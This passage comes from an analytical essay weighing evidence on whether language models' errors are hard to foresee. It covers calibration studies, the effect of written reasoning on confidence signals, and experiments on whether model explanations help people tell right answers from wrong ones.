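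Vafa and colleagues tested this on eight real models, scoring how well each model's results matched what BERT predicted people would expect. When wrong answers counted the same as right ones, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small model called Alpaca scored worst, with 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, which corresponds to a 99% threshold for using the model, Alpaca scored best, with 0.392, and GPT-4 worst, with 0.379. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

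The reversal is very small for such a conclusion, especially as it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted expectations. The scores themselves are more informative than the difference between them. With that weighting, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong, and roughly equals people's average doubt that it would answer them correctly. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%, so they didn't anticipate most of either model's failures.

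Errors that make no sense to people are therefore harder for people to foresee. A program that learns from a model's record can pick up patterns that people miss, but it has a similar weakness. The predictor that Pacchiardi and colleagues applied to GPT-4o mostly missed errors on short questions that looked easy.

### A reason gives a checker something to test

Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia because a country's largest city is always its capital. A checker who knows nothing about Australia can reject this argument by thinking of Washington or Ottawa. If the model writes only "Sydney", the checker has to find out what the capital is. That takes seconds, but a checker given only the answer to a long calculation has to redo the whole calculation.

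A model's written reason may not be the real cause of its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies in which the correctness of a model's reasoning was only loosely related to that of its answer. In an example from *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025), a model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It reasoned that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, but then chose bradycardia, the correct answer. Although its reasoning contradicted this answer, the model gave it a probability about ten percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

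In other cases the reasoning clearly determines the answer, as it did when Yaldiz and colleagues swapped in reasoning from other questions. So each time, it is uncertain whether the reasoning caused the answer, and users of commercial models will find it hard to tell. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text, as Palod and colleagues point out.

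The real cause of an answer matters less for checking that answer than for predicting which other questions the model will get wrong. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model arrived at it, and a faulty step removes the support for an answer without showing that the answer is wrong, as in the bradycardia example. But if the model called Sydney the capital of Australia because it confuses capitals with largest cities, it will probably also fail on Turkey and Brazil. An explanation invented afterwards would not help predict those errors.

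Repeated sampling ignores the reasons behind an answer. It may even work better on errors with no plausible reason than on plausible misconceptions, if such errors vary more between runs. No study described here has sorted errors by the plausibility of their reasons to check this.

### What reasoning does to the confidence score

Having a model write out its reasoning also changes the signals that a checker might use instead of reading that reasoning. Studies of this effect appear to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from comparing results for different signals.

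The favourable evidence is mostly about stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six models trained to reason with similar models that weren't. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels for its answers to trivia and exam questions. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The improvement didn't depend on knowing more. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1's AUROC was 0.72, against 0.64. (The published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places on every set, which looks like a copying mistake, so the exact count deserves some caution.)

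To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had the model answer again. On trivia, the results were:

| Reasoning the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
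| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Calibration depended most on considering other answers and backtracking from mistakes. Reasoning that went straight to its conclusion left the model no better calibrated than no reasoning at all. Removing hedges such as "maybe" made the model overconfident, and it gave almost only two confidence values, 95% and 65%. However, those two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original range had.

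Hedging in the text is therefore a doubtful guide to errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgements were often unrelated to whether the answer was right. It also found that well-calibrated confidence was one of the strongest signs of a right answer.

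More reasoning doesn't keep improving calibration. When Yoon and colleagues made models continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning improved calibration on average, but that overconfidence grew once accuracy stopped rising. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in small models on questions designed to mislead them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also reports that longer reasoning worsened calibration on statements about climate and health, though its models had to judge how confident experts were in each statement rather than judge their own answers. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and a system that could search for evidence was right 89.3% of the time, which suggests that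 looking up a missing fact helps more than reasoning for longer.

The unfavourable evidence mostly concerns token probabilities. Fu and colleagues gave seven models the MMLU exam questions, asking for an answer either at once or after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and the rise was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of that difference is probably a ceiling effect, because right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. Still, ECE rose in five of the seven models (from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B) and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which also became more accurate. On the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, so reasoning could not change its accuracy, ECE rose in all seven.

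Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model measured an object at 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and the probability of the wrong answer climbed steadily as the reasoning got closer to stating it. As in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, the final probability mostly reflected the preceding text. Length doesn't explain the effect, since confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer. (According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones, so length can hint at an error.) Agreement between ten separate answers remained a reliable signal and often became more reliable.

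Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They combined eight error detectors, four open models, three ways of asking for step-by-step reasoning, four sets of tasks and two ways of grading. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If reasoning made no difference, it would be expected to fall in about half. In the paper's breakdown, which covers seven of the detectors, AUROC fell in 66% of combinations when answers were graded by word overlap and in 53% when they were graded by similarity of meaning. Since word overlap is the cruder method, the general effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

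In one case, a model asked to name Walter Matthau's first film mentioned "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" when prompted to reason step by step. Its answer was wrong, but its stated certainty could go from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling occasionally produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, which at least showed that the answer wasn't settled.

That example can be consistent with Yoon and colleagues' findings, even though both concern stated confidence. An ordinary model prompted for steps usually writes steps that lead straight to one answer, and Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration of ordinary models didn't improve as they wrote out such steps. Reasoning appears to help when it seriously examines whether the answer could be wrong. An error can be harder for an automatic checker to find when it comes with a fluent, one-sided argument.

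### Do readers notice?

A wrong answer is easy to notice if it clashes with something the reader knows. When Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", anyone who knew that Toronto is in Canada could see the mistake. A wrong birth year has no plausible reason behind it either, but it doesn't look wrong to a reader who doesn't know the right one.

Zhou and colleagues had people judge whether models' outputs were correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify, so the models' errors on other easy items could still do harm. People recognised which items were difficult but didn't become more suspicious of the answers to them.

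*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's explanations help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' own probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The researchers had picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which may have raised the models' scores.

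In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reason, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reason, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. If a missing reason made errors harder to notice, people should have done worse without one.

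The expressions of certainty were more useful. People rightly trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. This didn't help people choose better answers themselves, because most knew too little about the subjects.

Palod and colleagues compared kinds of explanation directly. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each person judged eight answers, all presented in the same way:

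| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

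People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished the two as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues' figures therefore don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help. With only about 100 wrong answers judged in each group, differences of four or seven points in the rate of accepting them could easily be due to chance. The clearest warning is that when participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

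An unconvincing reason may thus be a useful sign of error. Palod and colleagues also summarise a 2025 user study by Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in an explanation made them rely less on wrong ones. A coherent argument for a wrong answer lacks that clue. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe this danger in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Palod and colleagues based their two-sided explanations on a similar method in that paper.

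Another experiment gives two-sided arguments some support. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people discussed questions with a model before choosing between two answers. Those who also saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. People moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. Working with a model can also distort people's sense of how much they know. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people and models were each fairly well calibrated on exam questions when working alone, but people assisted by a model were much worse calibrated.

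The evidence supports only one of the claim's three parts, that these errors are hard to foresee, and in a weaker form than Schneier and Sanders gave it. Errors follow difficulty and topic to some extent, but enough of them fall on easy questions to surprise people. A missing reason makes errors harder to catch for a checker who works through an argument, but a plausible reason can be the greater problem for one who relies on probabilities. The experiments suggest the opposite of the claim for readers, who have a chance to object when an answer is absurd or its explanation is muddled. This evidence is indirect because the experiments varied the explanations, not the errors. A proper test would compare how often people and detectors catch plausible and implausible errors on equally difficult questions.
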